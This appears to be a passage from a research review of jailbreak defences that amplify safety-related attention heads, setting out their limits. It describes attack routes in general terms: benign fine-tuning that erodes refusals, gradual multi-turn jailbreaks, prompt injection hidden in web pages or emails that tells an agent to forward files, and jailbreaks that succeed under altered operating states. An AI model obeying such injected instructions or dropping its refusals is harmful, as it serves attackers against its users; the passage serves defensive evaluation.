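Further training could undo the gains. Chu and colleagues choose the heads from a snapshot of the model, and they acknowledge that their method doesn't account for how the safety circuit might change if someone later fine-tunes the model. This matters for companies that let customers fine-tune a hosted model. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-3 on harmless financial questions made it answer harmful requests far more often. An amplified model might lose its refusals in the same way, but neither adaptive study tests this.

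The adaptive tests also consist of single requests. PAIR runs for several rounds, but the target model receives each attempt as a new prompt. In a long conversation, an attacker can approach a harmful request gradually, and the model's own earlier answers become part of its input. AttentionSwitch scales heads only while the model reads the prompt. Software that rereads the whole conversation at each turn would therefore scale the heads on the earlier answers, but software that reuses its stored results would not, so the two could differ in how well they resist attacks.

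Agents, which are models that browse the web or use other tools, also face prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. Obidov and colleagues describe this as a separate threat from jailbreaks and don't test their defence against it. The instructions may look harmless on their own, such as a request to forward a file, so heads that respond to words like "bomb" may not respond to them.

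Robustness may also depend on the conditions in which a model runs. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares a model's ordinary state with several other operating states, using 520 harmful requests. Some requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat blocked in its ordinary state succeeded as jailbreaks in at least one other state. This happened across a wide range of harm categories, though much more often in some than in others. The adaptive tests of amplified models don't vary the operating state in this way.

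The largest model in the adaptive tests is Gemma-3, with 27 billion parameters, and the largest with a fixed edit has 8 billion. The researchers who sorted heads into suppressed and strengthened ones also ran a preliminary analysis on Llama-3 with 70 billion parameters, but they treat it as supplementary because few of their attacks on that model succeeded. The analysis examines how attacks affect the heads and doesn't test whether amplifying them makes the model safer.

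Independent checks are scarce too. Obidov and colleagues used ASGuard, which another group developed, as a baseline, and it did only slightly better than no defence under adaptive attack. They trained it on only 30 prompts, with settings they describe as consistent with the original implementation, though Park and colleagues list much higher learning rates. The groups that developed CBSE and AttentionSwitch didn't test each other's main method and used no models in common, so these studies don't compare the two methods under the same attack on the same model.

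The papers don't report any deployment of amplified models. In their experiments, the researchers who designed the defence also attack it, using open models on their own machines.
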